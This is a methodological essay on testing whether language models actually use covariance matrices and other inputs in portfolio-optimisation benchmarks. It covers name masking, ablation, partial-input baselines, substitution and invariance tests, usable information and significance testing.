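Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested how hiding names affects a model's trading in the CSI300, an index of large Chinese companies. Their main test model, Step-3.5-Flash, received figures based on prices and trading volumes, but no news. In one condition it also received the real stock codes and dates. In another, labels such as "asset_0006" replaced the codes, and day numbers replaced the dates. The figures were the same in both conditions.

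The model's explanations changed a great deal when labels replaced the real codes. With the codes, it described Kweichow Moutai as a leader in the liquor industry and Yangtze Power as a defensive utility, and neither description could have come from the figures. With the labels, it wrote about returns, volatility and rankings.

The model's median returns barely changed when real names and dates were hidden. When it could look up figures with research tools, it returned −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. When it received a fixed table of candidate shares, the returns were −3.61% and −3.76%. In a third version, it received only a list of shares and the state of its account, with no market data. It traded and lost 0.16% with the real names, and held cash when they were hidden. Zhu and colleagues also describe a check in which hiding the stock codes stopped the model from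 trading in all 25 cases, but the model did trade under masked names in both versions that supplied figures.

So the names had the most effect on whether the model traded when it had no other information. An ablation that deletes the matrix puts a model in a similar position. The model may then rely on what it learned about the assets in training, which would raise the restricted score and shrink the ablation difference, even if it calculates properly when it has the numbers. The evidence for this is limited, since only one model went through the full comparison and similar median returns can hide many different trades.

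Li and colleagues found bigger changes for individual models, but in both directions. They had eleven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using historical data from 2010 to 2020. Replacing tickers and company names with placeholders raised the Sharpe ratio for seven models and lowered it for four. Mistral-7B fell from 0.685 to 0.364, while Falcon3-7B rose from 0.382 to 0.614. If the models had mainly used the names to recall what had been profitable, hiding them should have lowered most of the ratios. Each model was run only once per condition and its replies were partly random, so some of the change may be noise.

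They also compared the models' ranking on the historical data with their ranking in 2025, after the training data of all eleven ended. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.779 with the names and 0.547 without them, so hiding the names made the historical test a worse guide to later performance. One possible reason is that replacing names with placeholders does not hide the period, and a model that can identify the years may still use memorized movements of the whole market.

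Models can also sometimes identify a company when its name is hidden. Dehkordi and Parvini (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, gave commercial models news about S&P 500 companies with the identities masked. The models identified the company in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. Models seem much less able to identify companies from numbers. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify shares from masked market data, the best model's first guess was right in 3.0% of cases, and its five guesses included the right share in 10.2%. The two tests used different markets and methods, but the contrast is plausible because only the news stories describe what a company does.

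Researchers who work with text have to do more than replace tickers. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes a system that changes the ticker AAPL to "STOCK_0026" and also replaces words such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" in the news. According to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), some researchers paraphrase the whole text to remove hints about the company. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that masking leaves subtler forms of memory intact. Using only data from after the model's training avoids the problem, but for popular models that period is short.

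Heavy masking also makes news harder to interpret. The same announcement can mean something different for a healthy company and for a retailer close to bankruptcy, so a model that can't tell which company it is reading about may misjudge the news. PortBench's portfolio questions don't have this problem because the formulas for the correct weights don't use names or news. A tester could replace the tickers with letters and delete the text without changing any correct answer.

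Labelling the assets with letters would not remove every clue. The restricted prompt still gives the mean returns and the risk-free rate, and an asset that returns 4.3% when the risk-free rate is 4% looks like a cash fund whatever its label.

### Scoring simple rules before testing a model

A tester can find weak questions before any model answers them. The tester writes several simple rules that use only the restricted prompt, scores their answers on every question, and keeps the questions on which all the rules do badly. The best rule's score on a question also limits how much using the matrix can improve the result. If a rule scores 0.99 without the matrix, using the matrix can add at most 0.01.

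For two assets, there is also an exact check. The correct weight moves in only one direction as the covariance rises, so calculating it at correlations of −1 and 1 is enough. If both give the same answer, the question can't show whether a model used the covariance. For XLY and STIP, both give 0.476.

Maximum-Sharpe questions need a wider choice of rules, because a model can guess in more ways. Simple rules are to use equal weights, to put everything into the asset with the highest mean return, or to put everything into the asset whose return is just above the risk-free rate. A more demanding rule is to look up a typical volatility for each kind of asset and assume that all correlations are zero, which imitates a model that recognises the asset names. A tester who used only equal weights would keep the BIL question, because they score 0.50 on it. But choosing the asset with a return just above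 the risk-free rate might well give the right answer, and using typical volatilities almost certainly would.

Good questions are not hard to construct. Take four assets, labelled P to S, with volatilities of 10%, 11%, 11% and 12%. P, Q and R have correlations of 0.95 with one another, and S is uncorrelated with all three. The task is to find the minimum-variance portfolio, and the restricted prompt gives only the volatilities. Q and R move almost exactly as P does but are more volatile, so the correct portfolio holds neither:

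| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance (correct) | 0.590 | 0 | 0 | 0.410 | 1.000 |
| All in the calmest asset | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Inverse to variance | 0.299 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.207 | 0.721 |
| Equal weights | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.696 |

The best of these rules falls 0.179 short of the correct answer, more than twice the most a careful solver ever has to lose on a two-asset question. The rules already have access to the volatilities, so this question also depends on the covariances themselves. A maximum-Sharpe question with the whole matrix deleted could leave an equally large gap and still test only whether the model needs the variances.

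A high score on the remaining questions does not prove that a model calculated its answers, because no list of rules covers every possible guess. The remaining questions are also less typical of ordinary portfolio problems, many of which have an obvious answer, so a tester who wants to know how accurate a model is in everyday use should report its score on the full set separately. The tester must choose the questions before seeing the models' replies. Keeping only the questions on which scores fell without the matrix would produce a drop even if no model had used the matrix.

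## What a difference in score does and does not show

Suppose a tester has chosen questions whose answers depend on the covariance matrix, deleted the matrix from the prompt and found that a model's average score is the same as before. It is tempting to argue like this:

1. The model scores as well without the matrix as with it.
2. So it did not need the matrix.
3. So it did not use the matrix when it had it.
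4. So its answers were format matching.

Zhao and colleagues reached the last of these conclusions in the first version of the PortBench paper and later dropped it.

If a model averages 0.97 both with and without the covariance matrix, it is fairly safe to conclude that it did not need the matrix to reach that average on those questions under that scoring rule. Its answers may still differ. For assets A and B, putting everything into A and weighting in inverse proportion to variance both score 0.99, although they place a fifth of the money differently. A model could give one answer with the matrix and the other without it, and its score would hardly change.

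It is much less safe to infer format matching from the fact that a model doesn't use the covariance, because the model can still do a real calculation with the other numbers in the prompt. The best defence of this inference is to define format matching relative to one input, so that here it means only that the answer doesn't depend on the covariance. The inference is then true by definition, but it no longer supports the broader claim that the model isn't reasoning with numbers.

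Doing well on a reduced prompt can even take extra reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options from multiple-choice items, without the questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning relied on superficial shortcuts, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed at the missing ARC question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it also chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues accept that written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still,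 few people would describe such inference as format matching, and a model that estimates a missing correlation from the kinds of fund involved would be doing something similar.

### From "did not need" to "did not use"

Language researchers have argued about this step for years. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models that saw only the hypothesis. The correct label depends on both sentences, but on six of ten datasets these models still did significantly better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset built from photo captions, they were right 69.0% of the time, against 34.3% for the most common label. The people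 who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. For instance, they often wrote about someone sleeping when they needed a sentence that contradicted the caption.

A model trained on part of the input in this way is called a partial-input baseline. Many researchers took its success as a sign that models trained on both sentences also relied on the clues and ignored the premise. But the baseline is a separate model, and it could only use the clues because it was trained without the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares it to a person who learns a task from examples with the context removed. That person has to rely on the clues, but someone who sees each example in full may still learn to do the task properly.

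They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on complete examples. They picked cases that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one case, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because she is walking an ox in a lush green field. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa gave the new correct answer on 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples and on about three quarters of another 300 from a related dataset, so it used the premise, but not reliably. It was right only 42% of the time when the rewriting changed a neutral pair into one where the premise implied the hypothesis.

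The same point applies to people. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark evidently didn't require the images, but we wouldn't infer from this that the radiologists hadn't looked at them.

Whether a model takes an available shortcut depends on the model and on the data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by replacing one part of each input with the matching part of an unrelated example and counting how often the prediction changes. Across ten datasets, reliance on the remaining part varied mainly with the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but used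 the replaced part of the input less, changing its answer less often when that part was swapped.

The clearest recent case is in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which studies benchmarks where a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and names the faulty step. In 310 of 311 logs from a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step, a pattern the benchmark's makers created unintentionally when they planted the errors. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time without using the text. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 could all have used this clue, but they scored only 56% to 59%. When Xu and Gao added a filler sentence to each later step, so that the clue pointed to the end of the log, only one of the 536 affected answers that the three models had got right moved to the end.

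By contrast, models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the later steps contained reasoning related to the task. This result is the best support for inferring that a model did not use information it did not need. A model trained on answers that a simple clue predicts may well learn to use the clue. The argument is weaker for PortBench, because its ten models were not trained on its questions.

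Asadi and colleagues offer another defence, based on outputs instead of scores. They argue that if removing the image doesn't meaningfully change a system's outputs, the system is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. This argument is persuasive over many varied questions. If a model returned the same weights with and without the matrix on hundreds of questions with very different correlations, by far the best explanation would be that it wasn't using the matrix. The argument is weaker for a single question. A model might assume a correlation of 0.3 when it has no figure, then read in the full condition that the correlation is 0.3. The weights would be identical only because the assumption happened to be right.

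### When the score falls

If a model's score falls when the matrix is deleted, the model may have been using the matrix, as testers usually conclude, or it may be doing badly because the prompt is now unusual. Elazar and colleagues reject simple deletion for this reason, citing work on image classifiers by Hooker and colleagues (2019). Blanking out the pixels that seem to matter most makes a picture unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and that alone could lower its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on the altered pictures. This makes the altered pictures familiar, but the retrained classifier is a new model, so its accuracy shows what information the pictures still hold, not what the original classifier relied on.

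A prompt without a covariance matrix is probably less unusual as input for a language model than a photograph full of grey squares is for an image classifier, because people often leave information out of their questions. But if the instructions still mention the deleted matrix, the model may refuse to answer, ask for the matrix or invent one.

Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from six benchmarks and put the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Models in this situation often described pictures they had never received, down to car number plates. When the researchers instead told GPT-5.1 that it had no image and should guess, its accuracy fell markedly. Since neither prompt contained an image, the size of an ablation difference must depend partly on how the tester words the restricted prompt. A careful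 tester would try several versions, including one that deletes the matrix without mentioning it and one that tells the model to estimate the covariances.

A fall in score can also come from a shortcut that needs the deleted input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme example from SNLI. They made three copies of every hypothesis, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with a single word naming that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, while a model that sees both parts can get everything right by copying the word. The drop in accuracy alone would suggest that the second model depends completely on comparing the two sentences.

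Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full premise. In one example, the word was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. With that word, the model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children in captions that mention cameras are usually smiling.

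In a maximum-Sharpe question, the corresponding shortcut is to put everything into the asset with the smallest variance. This rule requires the variances in the matrix, and it gives the right answer to the question about the Treasury bill fund BIL. If the asset names were hidden, a model using this rule could not apply it without the matrix, so deleting the matrix would lower the score even though the model had never used a covariance.

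### When the score stays the same

An unchanged average can mean that the model ignores the matrix, that the correct answers don't depend on it, or that gains on some questions offset losses on others. Xu and Gao write the difference between two methods' accuracies as G − L, where G is the share of cases that only the first gets right and L the share that only the second gets right. On a set of 163 failed agent runs, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that counts the words in one turn at a time each found 82 of the errors. Only 36 were the same, so each found 46 that the other missed.

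The two methods tied only because of the mix of errors in the test set. The classifier found 19 more of the errors that the benchmark's makers had planted and 19 fewer of the natural ones, so a different mix would have produced a winner. Xu and Gao were comparing two methods, but gains and losses can cancel in the same way when one model is tested with and without a matrix. For example, the matrix might help with strongly negative correlations but cause arithmetic mistakes when there are many assets.

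Combined scores can also hide changes. *Fine-MFA* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Sol model diagnosed AI agents' failures from logs that included screenshots. In cases that needed both text and images, masking the relevant images lowered its accuracy at naming the main cause from 36.6% to 29.7%. A combined score that included naming the main cause changed by only 0.4 points in the same cases. The paper attributes this small difference to opposing changes.

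Comparing scores question by question is therefore better than comparing averages. Zhao and colleagues now report that 92% of the paired scores on two-asset questions and 72% on maximum-Sharpe questions were the same in both conditions. On the two-asset questions, this leaves little room for gains and losses to cancel. But the counts include zeros, so an unchanged score could come from two correct portfolios or two blank replies. Neither case shows whether the model used the matrix. To find out, a tester would have to start by comparing the portfolio weights.

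### When the score rises

Eight of the ten models in PortBench had a higher average score on the maximum-Sharpe questions without the matrix than with it. A model that didn't use the matrix should score about the same either way, so non-use alone doesn't explain a large rise.

One possibility is distraction. In a 2024 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Some models at the time subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190.

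A covariance matrix is relevant to the question, unlike the size of the kiwis, but it can still lead a model away from a good guess. A model that recognises BIL may simply pick it when there is no matrix, but when given one may attempt the full optimisation by hand and make a mistake halfway through. It would then score worse because it used the matrix, so a rise in score after the matrix is deleted can be evidence that the model was using it.

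The model may also misread the table. If it is off by one row, it mistakes one asset's variance for another's and may put most of the money into the most volatile asset. Zhao and colleagues now say that their ablation can't distinguish problems reading the table from problems with numerical reasoning.

The third possibility is that the model runs out of tokens. Many current models write long working before they answer, and testers limit the length of the reply. The first version of the PortBench paper gives the limit as 4,096 tokens. A model given a matrix has more to calculate, so it may reach the limit before it states any weights, and score zero.

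This is only a hypothesis for PortBench, but the scores are compatible with it. Under cosine scoring, equal weights get at least 1/√n on a question with n assets, which is 0.5 for four assets and 0.289 for twelve. Kimi-K2.6 averaged 0.280 with the matrix, so equal weights would have done better on questions with twelve assets or fewer. Either it often put most of the money into the wrong assets, or many of its replies were unreadable. For example, 14 perfect replies and 36 blank ones would average 0.280.

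Blank replies could also lower the score when the matrix is removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.992 with the matrix and 0.660 without it. Thirty-three perfect replies and 17 blanks would also average 0.660, so the fall may not show that the model used the covariances, though it looks like the benchmark's best evidence that any model did. A reply might be blank because the model wrote about the missing figures until it reached the limit, or because it declined to give any weights.

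To find out why the score rose, it would help a lot to know each reply's length, whether the model finished or hit the limit, and whether the scoring program could read the weights. If truncation explains the rise, most of the zeros in the full condition should come from replies that the limit cut off, and a higher limit should remove most of the effect. Zeros from complete replies with badly formatted weights would suggest a parsing problem. If there were few zeros, distraction or misreading would be more likely.

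Reporting the share of readable replies and their average score separately would also help, because the overall score is the product of the two. Suppose a model gives 45 readable replies out of 50 without the matrix, averaging 0.80, and 25 with it, averaging 0.95. Its overall score falls from 0.72 without the matrix to 0.475 with it, even though its readable replies are better on average with it. Those 25 replies may be to easier questions, so the fairest comparison of quality uses only the questions with a readable reply in both conditions.

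### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), who are not the Xu and Gao of the agent study, proposed a formal version of the with-and-without comparison, called usable information. Ordinary information theory measures what an unlimited reasoner could learn from an input. By that standard, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, even for a reader without the key. Usable information measures what a particular family of models can get out of the input.

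The definition starts from surprise. If a model gives the correct answer y a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A probability of 0.5 means 1 bit of surprise and a probability of 0.25 means 2 bits. Call the family of models V, the matrix M and the rest of the prompt R. Let H(Y | R) be the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve from the rest of the prompt alone, and H(Y | R, M) the lowest it can achieve with the matrix as well. The usable information in the matrix is the difference:

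I(M → Y | R) = H(Y | R) − H(Y | R, M)

Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) added a version for single examples, called pointwise usable information. Adapted to the matrix, it is

PVI = log₂ g(y | r, m) − log₂ g₀(y | r)

where g is the best model in the family with the matrix, g₀ is the best without it, and r and m are the prompt and matrix of one question.

Suppose A and B have volatilities of 1% and 2%, and a model is asked whether the minimum-variance portfolio holds any B. The answer is no if the correlation is 0.5 or more, and yes otherwise. The model gets four such questions, two with the answer yes and two with the answer no. Without the correlation, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit every time. Suppose that with the correlation it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on three questions and 0.25 on the fourth. The pointwise values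 are then 0.85 bits on each of the first three and −1 bit on the fourth, where the correlation lowered the probability the model gave the correct answer. The four values average 0.39 bits.

Because the measure uses probabilities, it can detect changes that a right-or-wrong score misses. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the model chooses the same answer in both conditions, but the pointwise value is 0.58 bits.

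Like a partial-input baseline, though, it doesn't show whether one particular model, prompted in one particular way, used the matrix. In practice researchers train one model with the input and another without it, so the result measures "need" in a precise sense, as how much a family of models could gain from the matrix.

The true value also can't be negative on average, as long as the family includes models that ignore the matrix, because the best model could always do that. Kimi-K2.6's lower score with the matrix therefore shows that the model, as prompted, was far from the best possible user of it, not that the matrix contains negative information. In practice, the measure requires the probability of the correct answer, which not every commercial service reveals. Portfolio weights can also take infinitely many values, so a tester would probably have to turn each question into a choice between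 a few portfolios.

### What fifty questions can show

All these readings apply only if the difference in score is real. Zhao and colleagues asked each model the same fifty maximum-Sharpe questions with and without the matrix, and an average of 14 scores per model changed. Suppose that all 14 changed by a full point, with ten higher with the matrix and four lower. The average gain from the matrix would be (10 − 4)/50 = 0.12, which looks substantial.

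The simplest check is a sign test. It leaves out the 36 unchanged pairs and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, in 14 tosses. The probability is about 0.18, so a model that gained nothing from the matrix would produce a result like this fairly often. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05:

| Scores higher with the matrix | Scores lower with the matrix | Average gain | Two-sided p |
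|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

With 14 changes, the average gain would have to reach 0.20 to pass the usual threshold. Alternatively, the tester could ask more questions. If 100 questions gave the same proportions, 20 scores would rise and 8 would fall, and the p value would be 0.036.

But a large p value doesn't show that the matrix made no difference. In the example with ten gains and four losses, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from −0.02 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a gain of a quarter of a point. To claim that a model scores as well without the matrix, a tester needs a narrow interval around zero. If 28% of scores change by a full point, as they do here, an interval of ±0.05 requires about 430 questions, even when the gains and losses balance exactly.

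The sign test ignores the size of each change, which can matter a lot with cosine scores. If the matrix improves ten of 50 portfolios by 0.01 each, causes four blank replies where the model would otherwise have scored 1, and leaves the rest unchanged, the test counts ten gains and four losses, but the average score falls by 0.078. A tester should therefore report the average difference and its interval along with the number of gains, losses and blanks.

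Some scores would change even if the prompt stayed the same. If 10 of the 50 scores differ between two identical runs of the full condition, then 14 changes after deleting the matrix are weak evidence that the deletion had an effect.

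## Changing the numbers instead of removing them

Deleting the covariance matrix also changes the length and layout of the prompt. A substitution test avoids this by replacing the matrix with a different valid one of the same size and format and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. The tester then checks whether the answer changes as it should.

A substitution shows whether the model follows the matrix it is given, which an ablation can miss. A model that guesses well from the fund names may do equally well when the matrix is removed, yet still change its weights correctly with every new matrix.

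Finance researchers run a similar comparison on conventional optimisers. *Decision-Focused Covariance Hybrid for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) holds the predicted returns fixed, uses four different covariance matrices in turn and compares the resulting portfolios. An optimiser always uses its matrix, so the comparison is meant to find which matrix works best. When testing a language model, the tester already knows what each matrix implies and is checking whether the model uses it.

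### Three assets and two matrices

Take three assets, A, B and C, with equal volatility and equal expected return. In one version of the prompt, A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and C is uncorrelated with either. In the other version, B and C are the correlated pair and A stands apart. With every variance set to 1, the two matrices differ in only two places:

| Entry | A–B matrix | B–C matrix |
|---|---|---|
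| Each variance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0.9 | 0 |
| Covariance of A and C | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of B and C | 0 | 0.9 |

In the minimum-variance portfolio, every asset held has the same covariance with the portfolio as a whole. Otherwise, moving a little money from one asset to another would lower the variance. Under the A–B matrix, A's covariance with the portfolio is w_A + 0.9w_B. A and B are interchangeable, so their weights are equal and this covariance is 1.9w_A. C's covariance with the portfolio is w_C, so C's weight must be 1.9 times A's. Since the weights sum to one, A and B get 0.256 each and C gets 0.487. A and B together get only slightly more than C because they move so closely together that holding both is almost like holding one asset.

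Under the B–C matrix, the large weight must move to A, which gives 0.487, 0.256 and 0.256.

The two prompts contain the same numbers in different places. A rule that uses only the variances gives the same answer to both. Swapping A and C turns one prompt into the other, so they are equally difficult. If a model does worse on one of them, harder arithmetic is not the reason.

As with two assets, the cosine score is too lenient to show much here. Equal weights score 0.951 both times. A model that answers the B–C prompt with the weights for the A–B matrix still scores 0.856, although its portfolio has 22% more variance than necessary.

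### Measuring the movement

It is more informative to measure how far the weights move. Let u₁ and u₂ be the model's weights for the two matrices, and w₁ and w₂ the correct ones. The response is the model's change projected on the correct change:

R = (u₂ − u₁)·(w₂ − w₁) / |w₂ − w₁|²

The numerator is the sum, over all weights, of the model's change multiplied by the correct change. The denominator is the sum of the squared correct changes. R is therefore 1 if the model's weights change exactly as they should and 0 if they don't change. This measure is an illustration, not an established metric.

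In the example, A's weight should rise by 0.231, C's should fall by 0.231 and B's should stay the same. The response then reduces to the change in A's weight minus the change in C's, divided by 0.462. These are the results for some possible replies:

| Behaviour | Weights for the A–B matrix | Weights for the B–C matrix | Cosine scores | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.256, 0.256, 0.487 | 0.487, 0.256, 0.256 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1 |
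| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.951 and 0.951 | 0 |
| Same answer twice | 0.256, 0.256, 0.487 | 0.256, 0.256, 0.487 | 1.000 and 0.856 | 0 |
| Moves too little | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.985 and 0.985 | 0.43 |
| Moves too much | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.980 and 0.980 | 1.73 |
| Favours the correlated pair | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.830 and 0.830 | −0.87 |

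The model that moves too little and the one that moves too much have nearly the same cosine scores, but the second reacts four times as strongly as the first. The last model clearly uses the matrix, since its weights change by almost the right amount, but they change in the opposite direction to the correct one.

The response measures only how far the weights move in the correct direction. If a model starts from equal weights and raises A by 0.231 by lowering B instead of C, the response is 0.5, even though half the change is in the wrong asset. The response also ignores any error that both replies share. A model that always gives B 0.1 too much and A 0.1 too little, but is otherwise correct, would still have a response of 1. A tester should therefore also report how close the weights are to the correct ones.

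Random variation between runs also affects the response. Suppose the gap between A's weight and C's varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 when the prompt stays the same. The response from one pair of replies then has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a response of 0.2 could easily be noise. Running each prompt five times and averaging the weights reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07. Choosing matrices whose correct answers are far apart also reduces it, because the denominator is then larger.

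### Checks that need no answer key

With some substitutions, testers can check a model's answers without knowing the correct weights. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which compares a program's outputs for related inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language processing with a method called CheckList. Two of its test types apply here. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should move the output in a known direction.

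Their examples include services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines should not change the verdict, but it changed Google's in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the verdict more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases with Google's service. Neither test required anyone to label the original tweets. The figures date from 2019, and only the method carries over to portfolio questions.

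For a portfolio, one invariance test is to reorder the assets. If the prompt lists C, A and B instead of A, B and C, and the tester rearranges the rows and columns of the covariance matrix to match, each asset must keep the same weight. A model that favours whichever asset is listed first will fail.

Another change is to multiply the whole matrix by a positive constant. For example, writing returns as decimals instead of percentages divides every entry by 10,000. Scaling the matrix multiplies every portfolio's variance by the same constant, so the lowest-variance portfolio stays the same. The maximum-Sharpe weights don't change either, because every portfolio's ratio is divided by the square root of the constant.

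A third invariance test changes how a number is written but not its value. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 336 pairs of school mathematics problems in which, for example, "$5" becomes "5 dollars" and "60%" becomes "60 percent". It counts a flip when a model solves the original and fails the rewritten version. A tester should also count answers that go from wrong to right, because if there are as many of these, the notation may not be causing the flips.

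A model that always gives equal weights passes all of these checks, so invariance tests can expose a faulty method but can't show that a model uses the matrix. Directional tests can, provided the tester carefully works out which way the weights should move. In the example of A, B and C, C's correct weight is (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between A and B. It rises from 0.333 when ρ is zero to 0.429 at 0.5 and 0.487 at 0.9. But a higher correlation between two assets can also increase the weight of one of them. If their volatilities are 1% and 2% and there is no third asset, raising the correlation from zero to 0.3 increases the less volatile asset's weight from 0.8 to 0.895.

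If the covariance between two assets rises and nothing else changes, the product of their weights in the minimum-variance portfolio cannot rise. In the three-asset case, the product falls from 0.111 to 0.066 when the correlation goes from zero to 0.9. In the two-asset case, it falls from 0.16 to 0.094 when the correlation goes from zero to 0.3.

The reason is that a higher covariance adds to a portfolio's variance in proportion to this product. Under the old matrix, the old portfolio was at least as good as the new one. If the new portfolio had the larger product, its variance would rise more, so it could not have become the better of the two. A tester can check the rule from a model's two replies without solving either problem. A model that gives equal weights both times still passes, since the product doesn't change, unless the tester requires the product to fall. Requiring a fall is fair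 when the correct portfolio also holds a third asset and there is no return floor.

These tests take little work to run on a benchmark like PortBench, because Zhao and colleagues generate its questions with a program that could also produce several matrices for each one.

### Placebo and impossible matrices

A placebo matrix is a table with the usual size and layout but no bearing on the answer, such as the covariances of other assets, clearly labelled as such. The tester adds it to the prompt without the real matrix to separate the effect of having a table from the effect of its contents. The same method works for the risk reports that trading agents receive.

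Suppose a model scores 0.70 with no matrix, 0.55 with a placebo and 0.90 with the real matrix. An ablation would show a gain of 0.20. The placebo splits this into a loss of 0.15 from adding a large table and a gain of 0.35 from the relevant figures. For Kimi-K2.6, a placebo score near 0.280, its average with the matrix, would suggest that any such table disrupts its replies. A score near 0.710, its average without the matrix, would suggest that the disruption comes from trying to use the relevant figures.

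The label is essential. Without it, the model can reasonably be expected to calculate with the wrong covariances, and a low score against the original answer would suggest that it did. An unlabelled matrix from another question is an ordinary substitution, so the tester should score the reply against the answer which that matrix implies.

An impossible matrix contains correlations that no set of returns could have. If A and B both have a correlation of −0.9 with C, then A and B must tend to move together, with a correlation of at least 0.62. A matrix that gives all three pairs a correlation of −0.9 is therefore impossible, even though each correlation is plausible on its own. If each variance is 1, an equally weighted portfolio would have a variance of (3 − 5.4)/9, or about −0.27, but a variance can't be negative. A matrix is called positive semidefinite if no combination of weights gives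 a negative variance, so this matrix is not positive semidefinite.

A model that points out the contradiction must have compared the entries. But a model that returns equal weights without comment may have ignored the matrix, or it may have applied the textbook formula, which gives equal weights here because the three assets are interchangeable.

Testers can also create impossible matrices by accident. In the earlier example with assets P, Q, R and S, the first three have correlations of 0.95 with one another. Lowering only the correlation between P and Q to 0.5 makes the matrix impossible, because two assets that each have a correlation of 0.95 with R must have a correlation of at least 0.805 with each other. If a model then gives odd weights, the tester's mistake may be the cause.

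### New numbers in old word problems

Researchers have used substitution much more widely on mathematical word problems than on portfolios. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes a line of work in which researchers alter values to check whether a model is reciting its training data. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models.

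Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

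The statistics soon drew criticism, first in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. The original test treated each model's accuracy on the 100 source problems as an exact benchmark. But those problems are a sample too, and an accuracy of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant on the critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions because they think that someone who really understands a question should get every version right, and that variation between versions is therefore evidence that a model has not understood.

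That reply has some merit, because a model that solves a problem with one set of numbers and fails with another doesn't have a fully reliable method. But unreliable arithmetic could cause the failure just as well as a lack of reasoning could.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested both points. They reran 20 of the open models and accounted for the similarity among each problem's 50 versions. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The remaining causes seemed to differ between models. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns.

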